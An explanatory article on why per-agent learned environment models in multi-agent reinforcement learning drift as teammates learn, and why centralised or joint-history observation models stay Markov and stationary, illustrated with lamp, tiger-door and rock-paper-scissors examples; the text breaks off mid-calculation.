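# Why learned environment models in multi-agent reinforcement learning can be non-stationary, and when centralised observation models avoid this

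## What is a learned environment model when several agents learn at once?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act and learn in the same environment at the same time. Because trial and error takes a lot of practice, many systems also learn an environment model, which predicts what will happen next, and let the agents practise inside it. This often works well with a single agent. When there are several, a model that one agent fits only to its own observations and actions also reflects its teammates' behaviour, which changes as they learn. A centralised model, whose inputs include every agent's actions, can avoid this problem, but it needs information that no single agent has.

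### One agent and its environment

Reinforcement learning usually models a single learner's problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each time step, the agent picks an action a in the current state s and receives a numerical reward r, and the environment moves to a new state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent aims to find a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which later rewards count for less.

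The definition rests on two assumptions. The first is that the future depends only on the present state and action, which is the Markov property. The second is that the transition probabilities and rewards stay the same over time, which is what Wong and colleagues mean by a stationary environment.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of a corridor with three cells. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, and entering the right-hand cell earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. With γ = 0.9, the expected return V from the middle cell under the policy "always step right" satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so V is about 0.976. An agent that knows the success probability can calculate V without taking a step. Otherwise, it can estimate the probability from a few dozen steps and then calculate V, which is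 a simple case of model-based reinforcement learning. Model-free methods skip the estimate and adjust the policy directly from experience.

### Practising inside a learned model

Most of the methods that matter here follow a loop that goes by the name of Dyna:

1. Collect data. The agent acts in the real environment with its current policy and stores every transition (s, a, r, s').
2. Fit the model. The training procedure picks the model parameters θ that make the stored transitions most probable. In symbols, θ maximises the sum of log P̂(s', r|s, a) over the data, where the hat marks a learned approximation. This is maximum likelihood. If 39 of 50 steps in the corridor succeeded, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the success rate is 0.78.
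3. Improve the policy. The agent generates imagined rollouts, which are trajectories from the model instead of the real environment, and learns from them.
4. Go back to the first step with the improved policy.

The loop is old but still in use. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong (2026)* evaluates five game-playing agents and finds the same broad pattern in all of them.

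The loop can use one real transition for many policy updates. Sutton's early Dyna paper, *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (about 1990), tested this on a maze of 6 by 9 cells with a reward only at the goal. Without a model, the system learned roughly one more step of the route on each trip, working back from the goal. With 100 imagined steps for every real one, it had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip.

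Modern versions replace the maze with simulated robots and the table of transitions with neural networks. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated "ant" in 300,000 real steps to a level that a strong model-free method reached in 3 million. Their method also makes 20 to 40 policy updates per real step, but these updates alone don't explain the difference. When they gave the model-free method a similarly high number of updates without model data, it learned slightly faster but still did not catch up.

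In those experiments the "real" environment was a simulator, where steps are quick and easy to run. Reducing the number of real steps matters more on physical machines, because trials are slow, wear out hardware and often need a person to reset the scene. In *WorldSample*, Xue, Xu and colleagues (2026) added a learned video model to the training of a robot arm on five manipulation tasks. Average success was 82%, compared with 56% for a baseline that learned from real trials with human help. Training steps fell from 56,000 to 23,000, while time fell less sharply, from 83 minutes to 64.

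All of this depends on the model being accurate enough, because small errors accumulate as a rollout gets longer. Janner and colleagues found that on a hopping task their model stayed accurate over 200 steps, but rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. They instead started many short rollouts from states the agent had visited in the real environment.

### Several agents, each with a partial view

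When several agents act at once, P(s'|s,a) no longer makes sense if a is only one agent's action. *MA-JEPA* (Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) gives an example from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of cooperative combat tasks built on a video game. Whether an enemy unit survives the next step depends on which target the whole team attacks. The agents also tend to observe different things, and often cannot share their observations while acting.

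The standard formal model for such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, the online posting of a paper from 2000, set out its main parts, and Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, gives the version that most learning research now uses. For a team of n agents it has these parts:

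- The central state s is the full state of the environment. No agent need observe it.
- The joint action a = (a¹, …, aⁿ) lists what all the agents do at one time step.
- The transition function P(s'|s,a) gives the probability of the next state. Its input is the joint action.
- The joint observation o = (o¹, …, oⁿ) lists what all the agents see at one time step.
- The joint observation function O(o'|s',a) gives the probability that the agents see o' after the joint action a has led to state s'.
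- The reward R(s,a) is a single number for the whole team.

Each agent i then has a private action-observation history hⁱ of everything it has seen and done so far in the episode. Its policy πⁱ(aⁱ|hⁱ) can depend only on that history. Since the agents choose separately, the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities, π¹(a¹|h¹) × … × πⁿ(aⁿ|hⁿ). The superscript −i means all agents except i, so π⁻ⁱ denotes the other agents' policies.

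Some texts, such as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)*, let the policy depend only on the current observation. This is simpler, but Amato warns that such policies can do arbitrarily worse than policies with memory, because a single observation may omit information the agent needs.

The running example is a lamp. *Centralized Model and Exploration Policy for Multi-Agent RL* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that sees a light go from off to on because another agent has switched it. The table adds the remaining parts needed for a complete Dec-POMDP with two agents, a watcher and a switcher.

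| Part | In the lamp example |
|---|---|
| State s | The lamp is on or off |
| Watcher's action a¹ | Forecast "on" or "off" for the next time step |
| Switcher's action a² | Press the switch or leave it alone |
| Transition function P | A press flips the lamp; otherwise it stays as it is |
| Observation function O | The watcher sees the lamp perfectly; the switcher, in another room, sees nothing |
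| Reward R | 1 to the team if the watcher's forecast comes true, 0 if not |

The team can earn the full reward in more than one way. The switcher can never press while the watcher always forecasts "no change", or the switcher can press at every step while the watcher always forecasts the opposite of what it sees.

Most Dec-POMDPs are much harder to solve than this one. Bernstein and colleagues proved that even with two agents, finding the best joint policy over a finite horizon is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. Learning methods look for approximate solutions instead. Model-free ones often need millions or billions of samples even when the states and actions are simple, according to Zhang and colleagues, and this is a strong reason to use a model.

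In an MDP, a learned model only has to predict next states and rewards. Policies in a Dec-POMDP run on observations, so the model also has to generate observations for imagined rollouts. A full learned model therefore has a transition part P̂(s'|s,a), a reward part R̂(s,a) and an observation model Ô(o'|s',a).

A simpler option is to give each agent its own model, which predicts the agent's next observation from its current observation and its own action. The watcher's model would predict the lamp's next state from its current state and the watcher's forecast, without taking the switch as an input. Applying a single-agent method unchanged produces this per-agent design. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders (2026)* observes that most existing world models (another name for learned environment models) take this single-agent view and represent other agents only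 as part of the environment.

### Who may see what, and when

The full model needs data that no agent has when it acts, because the watcher does not see the switch and the switcher does not see the lamp. The usual solution is centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). During training, the learning algorithm may use information from all agents, and the central state if it is available. After training, each agent acts on its own history.

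Amato traces the idea of CTDE through the planning literature on Dec-POMDPs to the economic theory of teams in the 1950s, where a solution is worked out for the whole team and each member is then given a part of it. He adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined CTDE, and he applies the term to any use in training of information that the agents will lack later. The centralised phase typically takes place in a simulator, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (2024)* notes. The central state is then easy to obtain, because the simulator has to track it anyway. A team of real robots that learn while operating may have no such record.

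The most familiar centralised component is a critic, a learned estimate of the return that may take the state and the joint action as inputs. It helps train the policies but is not used during execution. An environment model can likewise be used only in training, to generate imagined rollouts from which the agents learn.

If the policies learn directly from the model's central state during rollouts, they come to depend on information that will be missing at execution, a problem that Kaplowitz and colleagues single out in their account of centralised models. A rollout should therefore pass each policy only what its agent would have observed.

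### Three things that can change during training

"Non-stationary" is a slippery word in this field, because several things change while agents learn, and they call for different remedies.

The environment's own rules may change. Sutton tested this by letting his systems learn a short path through a maze for 1,000 time steps, then blocking it and opening a longer one. This changed P itself, so any model of the old maze was wrong. Two of the three Dyna systems found the new path after about 800 steps, while the other earned almost no more reward. In the lamp example, the same thing would happen if an electrician rewired the switch halfway through training. The Dec-POMDP as defined above excludes such changes, since P, O and R are fixed.

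The learned model's parameters also change each time the loop returns to the fitting step, even with one agent in an unchanging environment. When Xue and colleagues refitted their video model on the robot's own trials, its score on a standard measure of image fidelity rose from 8.5 to 28.4 decibels, though the physics of the arm had not changed. Growing model error is also easily mistaken for a changing environment. Janner and colleagues found that a model's error grows as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data, because the new policy visits states that are rare in the model's training data. The error grew more slowly for models with more data. In such cases the correct prediction for a given state and action stays the same, but the model has too few examples to get it right.

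Each agent faces other agents whose policies, π⁻ⁱ, keep changing because all the agents are learning. Wong and colleagues call this the moving-target problem, in which the best policy for one agent changes whenever the others' policies do. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct while their policies are frozen, but incorrect once they are all learning together.

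This last kind of change makes multi-agent models different, and I discuss only this kind from here on. In the lamp example, the wiring stays the same and the watcher can have unlimited data, but the switcher, which used to leave the switch alone, has begun to press it.

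## Why does one agent's model change when the other agents learn?

The watcher's model does not take the switch as an input, so it has to learn the switcher's habits as well as the wiring. Its predictions stay correct only as long as those habits don't change.

### When the agent can see the whole state

Suppose first that every agent sees the central state s. The other agents then choose their actions a⁻ⁱ with probability π⁻ⁱ(a⁻ⁱ|s). To find the chance of a next state s' from agent i's side, take each combination of actions the others might choose, multiply its probability by the chance that it leads to s', and add up the results:

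Pⁱ(s'|s,aⁱ) = Σ π⁻ⁱ(a⁻ⁱ|s) × P(s'|s,aⁱ,a⁻ⁱ), where the sum runs over all a⁻ⁱ.

Averaging P over the other agents' actions a⁻ⁱ is called marginalisation. The environment's function P stays fixed, but the weights π⁻ⁱ are the other agents' policies, so the weighted average Pⁱ changes when those agents learn. A per-agent model can only learn Pⁱ, because its data do not include a⁻ⁱ. The expected reward changes in the same way, with R(s,a) in place of P.

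The survey *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) describes how each agent's perceived transition and reward functions change during training. *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Pritz and Leung, 2025) adds that single-agent algorithms lose their convergence guarantees as a result.

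In the lamp example, let the switcher press with probability q at every step. If the lamp is off, a press turns it on for certain and no press leaves it off, so the sum has two terms:

P¹(on|off) = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q.

If q rises from 0.1 early in training to 0.9 later while the wiring stays the same, the watcher's correct predictions change. The probability that an unlit lamp turns on rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and the probability that a lit lamp stays on falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

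With more teammates, small changes in each policy can add up to a large change in the prediction. Suppose ten switchers share a lamp that flips if at least one of them presses. If each goes from never pressing to pressing on 5% of steps, the lamp goes from never flipping to flipping on about 40% of steps, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. Such changes are routine because learning agents explore by taking some random actions, and usually take fewer as training goes on. The model can therefore drift even after every agent's preferred action has stopped changing. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, list the other agents' exploration as an obstacle to coordination, separate from non-stationarity.

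### When part of the state is hidden

In a Dec-POMDP, agent i has only its own history hⁱ, and the others act on histories h⁻ⁱ that it cannot see. The correct prediction of its next observation becomes

P(o'ⁱ|hⁱ,aⁱ) = Σ B(s,h⁻ⁱ|hⁱ) × π⁻ⁱ(a⁻ⁱ|h⁻ⁱ) × P(s'|s,a) × Oⁱ(o'ⁱ|s',a),

where the sum runs over everything agent i does not know: s, h⁻ⁱ, a⁻ⁱ and s'. Oⁱ is agent i's part of the joint observation function. B is the probability of a particular hidden state and particular histories for the others, given what agent i has seen and done.

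P and Oⁱ are fixed, as before. The other agents' policies appear in the second factor, but they also affect B. The hidden state depends partly on the other agents' earlier actions, so what an observation implies about that state depends on their policies.

*Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) includes a two-agent version of the "tiger problem" that shows the size of this effect. The agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and riches behind the other. Each agent can listen or open a door. If both listen, the tiger stays where it is, and each agent hears it on the correct side with probability 0.85. If either opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and the sounds at that step carry no information. Neither agent sees what the other does.

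Suppose the tiger is equally likely to start behind either door, and agent 1 listens and hears it on the left. The probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.85 if agent 2 also listened, and 0.5 if agent 2 opened a door. If agent 2 opens a door 10% of the time, the correct probability is therefore 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.815. If agent 2 opens a door 90% of the time, it is 0.535.

If both agents are certain to listen at the next step, agent 1 will hear the tiger on the left again with probability 0.72 with the first partner and 0.52 with the second. Both partners act the same way at that step, so the difference comes entirely from what the first sound implied about the tiger's position.

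The board game Battleship has the same structure on a larger scale. Each player secretly places a fleet at the start, and the opponent's layout is a hidden state for the rest of the game. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026), which presents a learned-model system for two-player zero-sum games, uses Battleship as a thought experiment. A per-agent model might learn from past games that certain opponent layouts tend to go with the player's own layout. Against a new opponent, a hit or miss that contradicts this pattern would make everything the model generates afterwards unreliable.

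The problem comes from knowing only one agent's history. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives an expression for the probability of a state given the joint history of all agents, and no policy appears in it. Each agent's choices depend only on its own history, so once all the histories are known, the probabilities of those choices are the same for every candidate state and cancel out. Agent i's own policy cancels from B for the same reason. But a simpler model that uses only the current observation also leaves out agent i's past actions, so even the agent's own learning can change which predictions are correct.

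### What stored experience teaches the model

Most systems keep past transitions in a replay buffer and fit the model to all of them. Suppose the watcher's buffer holds 10,000 transitions that began with the lamp off. The watcher collected 9,000 of them while the switcher pressed with probability 0.1, and 1,000 after that probability rose to 0.9. On average, the lamp came on in 900 of the old transitions and 900 of the new ones, so the maximum-likelihood prediction is 1,800 out of 10,000, or 0.18. Wong and colleagues describe fitting a dynamics model by minimising squared error, which gives the same answer because the average minimises squared error.

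The model fits its data perfectly, but its estimate of 0.18 is far from the current value of 0.9. In imagined rollouts, the forecast "off" is correct 82% of the time, so the watcher learns to forecast "off". In the real environment, that forecast is correct 10% of the time. Further training inside the model makes the watcher give the wrong forecast more consistently.

New data correct this slowly. If the buffer keeps everything, the prediction reaches 0.5 only after 9,000 new transitions, when there are as many new ones as old. If the buffer holds 10,000 transitions and drops the oldest first, 5,000 new ones are enough. By then the switcher may have changed again, perhaps in response to the watcher. A smaller buffer would shorten the delay, but it would also discard data about things that have not changed, and the purpose of the model was to learn from few real steps. Papoudakis and colleagues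 note that outdated experience in a replay buffer can also harm decentralised learning without a model.

Other agents' old policies can also distort imagined rollouts through the states where those rollouts begin. Many systems follow Janner and colleagues in starting rollouts from stored states. In the tiger problem, suppose the buffer was filled when agent 2 opened a door 10% of the time. The tiger is on the left in 81.5% of the stored moments when agent 1 has just heard it there. If agent 2 now opens a door 90% of the time, the correct figure is 53.5%. A rollout from one of these stored moments therefore starts with the wrong odds, even if the model predicts every later step correctly. Holeček and Lisý avoid this by starting every imagined game from the beginning, which they acknowledge scales badly to long games.

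Mixed data also break the Markov property. Of the 1,800 times the lamp came on, half were with the early switcher and half with the late one. If the stored transitions with the lamp on have the same mix, a lamp that has just flipped will flip again at the next step with probability (0.1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.5. After a step without a flip, the probability is only about 0.11. Although the watcher sees the lamp perfectly, the lamp's recent past helps predict its next state because it is evidence of which switcher was at work.

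*The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* (Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat, 2011) sets out formal conditions under which this happens to an independent learner, one that does not communicate with the others. Two of its concepts are "divergent learning paths" and the observability of the effects of others' actions. The lamp example illustrates both. Chance events early in training may decide whether the switcher ends up never pressing or always pressing. In the two cases, the watcher sees opposite results after the same lamp and forecast. One can call the watcher's world non-stationary, because its probabilities change over time, or non-Markov, because they depend on what happened earlier in training.

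### Why one agent's data cannot reveal the rules

Holeček and Lisý argue that a learner cannot use its own data to separate the environment's rules from the other player's behaviour, a problem they call "policy-physics entanglement". Without the other player's actions, the learner cannot identify the true rules, because different rules combined with different behaviour can produce the same results.

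Suppose the watcher sees the lamp flip on 10% of steps. At least three explanations fit:

| Wiring | How often the switcher presses | Flips the watcher sees | Flips if the switcher starts pressing at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A press always flips the lamp | 10% of steps | 10% | 100% |
| A press flips the lamp half the time | 20% of steps | 10% | 50% |
| The switch is dead and a fault flips the lamp | Any rate | 10% | 10% |

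More data of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the 10% but would never distinguish the three explanations. The differences between them matter as soon as the switcher changes, because each explanation then implies a different future for the lamp. If the data recorded the presses, the watcher could count how often a press flips the lamp and how often the lamp flips without one. Holeček and Lisý point out that in rock-paper-scissors, a table of results would need only nine transitions, one for each pair of moves.

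They call a model without the opponent's actions a "joint-system model", because it describes how the world works against one particular opponent. They conclude from this that centralised training is a "mathematical necessity" for learning a sound, stationary model. I think the argument supports only the narrower claim that the data must contain the others' actions, or something equivalent, for the model to recover the rules. In chess each player sees the other's moves, so one player's record of the game would be enough. A joint-system model also predicts correctly as long as the opponent stays the same.

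Some missing details don't matter. If two switches do exactly the same thing, you can't tell from the lamp which one somebody pressed, but a model doesn't need that information to predict the lamp's state.

Part of this argument applies only to competition, where a strong opponent can look for actions that the model predicts badly and choose them on purpose. Teammates in a Dec-POMDP share a reward and have no reason to do this, so the drift is a side effect of learning, though it can still be large, as in the lamp example.

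### A test with rock-paper-scissors

Holeček and Lisý tested the effect of leaving out the other player's actions in a version of rock-paper-scissors with one move's payoffs doubled. They compared their centralised model, which takes both players' moves as inputs, with a per-agent version in which each player's model used only that player's actions and observations. Both versions had the same architecture, training objective and optimiser. They trained each version for 1,000 gradient steps with 10 random seeds, and at each checkpoint they checked four batches of 2,058 imagined games against the real rules.

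| What the model predicts | Centralised model | Per-agent model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves and the end of the game | No error within 100 steps | No error within 100 steps |
| Observations | No error after about 200 steps | No error after about 600 steps |
| Rewards | Error falls to zero | Error rises to about 1.0 |

The per-agent model failed only on the reward, the one quantity here that depends on the opponent's move. It learned to predict the observations, but more slowly.

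If an outcome has the same probability whatever the other agents do, that probability comes outside the sum in the marginalisation formula. The remaining weights add up to 1, so the others' policies drop out and their learning cannot change the prediction. Only predictions that depend on the others' actions can drift. For example, when two robots push a box, a per-agent model's predictions of how one robot's motors turn its wheels could stay accurate throughout training, while its predictions of where the box goes would become outdated.

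Terry and Grammel (2020) include the same division in a mathematical model of learning in their unfinished draft, *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes*. In their model, an agent never loses information about the environment, but it loses some of its information about other agents whenever those agents learn something new. Terry and Grammel assumed this and did not test it.

The reward error of 1.0 is weaker evidence of drift than it looks, because a per-agent model would be expected to miss by about that much just from not seeing the opponent's move. Suppose that wins and losses involving the doubled move pay 2 and −2, that others pay 1 and −1, and that both players have settled on their equilibrium strategies. Every move then has an average payoff of zero. A per-agent model that knew the opponent's current strategy perfectly would predict zero each time and miss by 0.96 on average,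 because the opponent's next move is random. Holeček and Lisý do report that the error increased during training, and they attribute the increase to the model's dependence on past play. To measure drift separately, they would need to train another per-agent model against an opponent with a frozen policy and compare the two.

### When the model does not drift

A per-agent model stays correct if the other agents' actions don't affect the agent's observations or rewards, either immediately or later through the hidden state. One of Pritz and Leung's tasks comes close to meeting this condition. Their agents search a grid with three treasures, only one of which gives a reward, and can visit an "oracle" that briefly reveals which one it is. Before the agents start to learn, Pritz and Leung train a model on data from random behaviour to estimate the hidden state from an agent's history. In general,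 such a model would become less accurate as the partners moved away from random behaviour. In this task, however, no action can change which treasure gives the reward, and all the agents share the same observations, so the partners' behaviour can't distort what the model infers about the treasure.

The model also stays correct if the others' policies are fixed. Nair and colleagues used this fact in a planning method called joint equilibrium-based search for policies (JESP). It improves one agent's policy while holding the others fixed, then moves on to the next agent, and stops when changing any one agent's policy no longer helps. They observe that each agent then faces "a complex but normal single-agent POMDP" while the others are fixed. A POMDP is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the state directly.

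The hidden state of this POMDP includes the state of the world and everything the other agents have observed, because their observations determine what they will do next. In the tiger problem, a partner who has heard the tiger on the left three times may be about to open the right-hand door. An agent that tracks only the tiger's probable position would not predict this. The partner hears one of two sounds at each step, so after ten steps it has 2¹⁰ possible histories, which combine with the tiger's two positions to make 2,048 hidden states. The number of states keeps growing, but the rules that govern them do not change, and a per-agent model with enough memory could in principle learn those rules.

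In JESP this holds for one turn at a time. When the next agent's turn comes, a partner's policy has changed, so the agent faces a new POMDP. The planner can work out this POMDP directly because it already knows the environment's rules and every agent's policy, whereas a learning agent would have to collect new data.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, tested learning with fixed partners in a game much like the lamp example. Each of four agents chooses an action and predicts the others' actions, and the team earns more when the predictions are accurate. In one version, two of the agents followed fixed cycles of actions, starting each episode at a random point. Their policies never changed, but the learning agents needed the past to predict them. Learning agents with memory could work out where their partners were in the cycle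 and predict their next actions. Agents without memory did worse, and "blind" agents, which received no observations, failed to predict the fixed partners.

Drift also stops if all the agents settle on fixed policies, but this is not guaranteed. Papoudakis and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where one player starts to favour paper, the other learns to play scissors, the first adapts to that, and so on. Even when policies do settle, a model trained from a replay buffer keeps learning from the old policies' data until the buffer has discarded it or enough new data has diluted it.

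When the four agents in Tessera and colleagues' game learned together, they settled on actions that were easy to predict. Agents with memory scored 9.97, and this predictability let even blind agents without memory score 9.23. When Tessera and colleagues replaced two of the four with fixed-policy agents that the others had not trained with, the scores fell to 4.80 and 4.62. The remaining agents had learned policies without an environment model, and replacing a partner is a more abrupt change than a partner learning. Still, their predictions had been accurate only for the partners they trained with.

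## What must a model condition on to be Markov and stationary?

A per-agent model goes out of date because its inputs leave out things that depend on the other agents' policies. The natural remedy is to add inputs, but it is not obvious which ones are enough, because even a model that takes every agent's current observation and action can drift.

### Two separate conditions

Take a model with inputs x that predicts a target y, such as the next observations or the reward. Let h be the joint history, meaning everything that all the agents have observed and done so far, apart from the actions they are about to take. Let π be their joint policy. The two conditions are:

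- The model is Markov if, while π stays fixed, adding the history to the inputs would not change the correct prediction: Pr(y|x,h; π) = Pr(y|x; π).
- The model is stationary if the correct prediction is the same for every joint policy: Pr(y|x; π) = Pr(y|x; μ) for any two joint policies π and μ that can both lead to x.

The Markov condition holds if, under a fixed policy, adding history to the model's inputs would not change the correct prediction. Stationarity holds if the correct prediction for the same inputs stays the same when the policy changes. The correct prediction here is the one a flexible enough model would learn from unlimited data, so a model trained on too little data can be wrong even when both conditions hold.

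A model can meet either condition without the other. In the lamp example, suppose the switcher presses with probability q at every step, regardless of what happened before. The watcher's model is then Markov, because earlier observations don't help predict the next press. But it is not stationary, because the probability it gives for an unlit lamp turning on is q, which changes as the switcher learns.

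Conversely, a model can be stationary without being Markov. Suppose a lighthouse that the agents can't affect flashes on every tenth step and starts each episode at a random point in its cycle. A model whose only input is the current light should predict a flash after a dark step with probability 1/9, since one of the nine dark steps in each cycle comes just before a flash. Changing the agents' policies doesn't alter this probability, so the model is stationary. It isn't Markov, because knowing when the last flash occurred would let you predict the next one exactly.

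*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) uses "stationary" in another common sense, to mean that transition and observation probabilities don't depend on the time step within an episode. A Dec-POMDP's functions P and O are stationary in both senses, but a learned model can depend on the agents' policies even when the environment's rules never change.

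Control theorists often ask for both conditions at once. Aditya Mahajan's course notes on POMDPs (chapter *Introduction*) define an "information state" as a summary of the past that is sufficient to predict the immediate cost and the summary's own next value, with probabilities that do not depend on the policy. Predicting the cost is a separate requirement because a summary that always has the same value predicts its next value perfectly but is useless for predicting rewards, as Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024) point out in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*.

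### Three observation models compared

Zhang and colleagues apply the two conditions to three kinds of observation model:

| Model | Target | Inputs | Zhang and colleagues' assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Joint observation | Central state and joint action | Markov and stationary |
| Joint-observation | Joint observation | Previous joint observation and joint action | Not Markov |
| Per-agent | One agent's observation | That agent's previous observation and action | Neither Markov nor stationary |

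The centralised model is Markov and stationary because its target, the observation function O(o'|s',a), is part of the definition of a Dec-POMDP. This function depends only on the state and the joint action, and its probabilities are fixed. The per-agent model does not meet these conditions, for the reasons given in the previous section.

The comparison is slightly uneven. The centralised observation model takes the state s' that the team has just reached, whereas the other two must predict a step ahead. A separate transition model does that work in the centralised design. This doesn't affect the result, because the two parts together give

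Pr(o'|s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) × O(o'|s',a), summed over s',

which contains no policy and needs nothing from before s.

For the joint-observation model, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a light that comes on 10 time steps after somebody flips its switch. The central state includes a countdown that none of the agents can observe. A model that receives the countdown as input can predict the light exactly. A model that receives only the current joint observation can't distinguish a dark room where the light is about to come on from one where nobody has touched the switch. Adding the current joint action doesn't help, because the relevant action happened 10 steps ago. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model would need at least 10 past joint observations and joint actions.

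They describe the joint-observation model only as non-Markov and do not say whether it is stationary. It is not, even though its inputs include every agent's action and the previous section traced the drift to missing actions.

### Why the joint-observation model can drift too

The current joint observation o may be compatible with several hidden states. The correct prediction averages over them:

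Pr(o'|o,a; π) = Σ Pr(s|o,a; π) × P(s'|s,a) × O(o'|s',a), summed over s and s'.

The last two factors are the environment's fixed rules. The first is a weight, the probability that the hidden state is s when the agents observe o and choose a. It depends on the team's earlier policies, because they affect how often the team reaches s.

In a shorter version of the countdown, a lamp flashes exactly two steps after a press. The agents observe the lamp but not the presses, and the switcher presses with probability p at each step, independently of everything else. Whether the lamp flashes at the next step depends on whether the switcher pressed at the previous step. The current light reflects a press two steps ago, and the current action will affect the lamp two steps from now. Neither input gives any information about the previous step's press, so a model with only these inputs can do no better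 than predict a flash with probability p.

If p rises from 0.1 to 0.9 during training, so does the correct prediction. This is the same drift as in the watcher's per-agent model, even though the joint-observation model takes every agent's current action as an input. But the central state records whether a press is pending, so a model with that input predicts a flash with probability 1 or 0 and is correct for any p.

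The missing information can also be in earlier observations. In the tiger problem, the current pair of sounds leaves the tiger's position uncertain, and earlier sounds would narrow it down. How much they would help depends on whether the agents have been listening or opening doors.

Including the joint action can introduce a new dependence. The agents choose their actions from their histories, so an action is also evidence about the past. In the lighthouse example, an agent might learn to raise a flag just before each flash. A model with the current light and the agent's action as inputs should then predict a flash whenever the flag goes up, although the flag has no effect on the lighthouse. Before the agent learned to do this, the correct probability of a flash was 1/9.

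This can badly mislead a learned model. Go back to the delayed lamp and suppose the switcher tends to alternate: it presses with probability 0.9 if it left the switch alone at the last step, and with probability 0.1 if it pressed. Now the lamp is dark and the switcher leaves the switch alone. The dark lamp implies no press two steps ago, so an alternating switcher very probably pressed in between. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a flash at the next step is

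(0.9 × 0.9)/(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.99.

A joint-observation model fitted to these data will predict a flash when the lamp is dark and nobody presses. If the switcher then stops pressing, the real lamp goes dark permanently, but in imagined rollouts it would flash on about two-thirds of steps.

Sinha and colleagues derive the same kind of weighted sum for a single agent that compresses its history into a summary, such as its last few observations or the memory of a recurrent neural network. The weights are the long-run frequencies of the hidden states for each summary, which depend on the policy that collects the data. In their setting, Q-learning, a model-free method that estimates the return of each action, converges to the solution of an artificial MDP built from these weights. Two learners that summarise history in the same way can therefore reach different answers because they gathered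 data differently. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) proves a similar result for Q-learning with an added term that, for instance, encourages exploration.

Their theorems are about Q-learning, but a maximum-likelihood model with the same inputs would converge to the same weighted sum. The reasoning also applies to joint-observation models, because one can treat a team as a single agent that receives the joint observation and picks the joint action. Incomplete inputs can greatly reduce the return. In one of the examples from 2024, an agent that infers the hidden state from its past actions earns a return of 10, while the best deterministic policy that uses only the current observation, in the same way at every step, earns about 4.

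The weights do not change with the policy when the joint observation identifies the state, because one state then has weight 1 under every policy. Oliehoek and colleagues call such problems jointly observable. Willemsen, Coppola and de Croon (2021) state a similar requirement for the critic in *MAMBPO*: the joint observation must contain similar information to the full state. Zhang and colleagues use MAMBPO as their example of a joint-observation model.

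### Why the full joint history is enough

If the central state isn't available, a model can condition on the whole joint history instead. This works because the agents' policies cancel out, as the last section outlined.

Start with a record of two observations and one action, h = (o₀, a₀, o₁), where each entry lists the contributions of all the agents. Let b₀(s₀) be the probability that the episode starts in state s₀. The probability that the environment passes through hidden states s₀ and s₁ while the agents produce this record is

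b₀(s₀) × O(o₀|s₀) × π(a₀|o₀) × P(s₁|s₀,a₀) × O(o₁|s₁,a₀).

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a particular hidden path by dividing this product by its sum over all possible paths. The record is the same for every path, so the factor π(a₀|o₀) is the same in every term. It therefore cancels from the numerator and denominator, leaving only b₀, P and O.

A longer record adds one factor of each kind per step. The policy factor at step k is π(aₖ|hₖ), where hₖ is the record up to that point. It does not depend on any hidden state, so all the policy factors cancel, however long the episode is. We write b(s|h) for the resulting probability of the current state.

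The agents now choose their next joint action a. Since they choose it from h, the choice reveals nothing about s that h did not already reveal. The correct prediction is

Pr(o'|h,a) = Σ b(s|h) × P(s'|s,a) × O(o'|s',a), summed over s and s'.

The model does not depend on the agents' policies, so it is stationary. It is also Markov by the definition above, because its inputs contain the entire joint history. The central state is Markov in a stricter sense, because knowing the earlier hidden states would not improve predictions made from it, whereas it might improve predictions made from a joint history.

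The tiger problem shows the cancellation in numbers. Both agents listen and both hear the tiger on the left. Agent 1 listens with probability r and agent 2 with probability q, and the tiger is equally likely to start on either side. The two possibilities have these probabilities:

- Tiger on the left: 0.5 × r × q × 0.85 × 0.85
- Tiger on the right: 0.5 × r × q × 0.15 × 0.15

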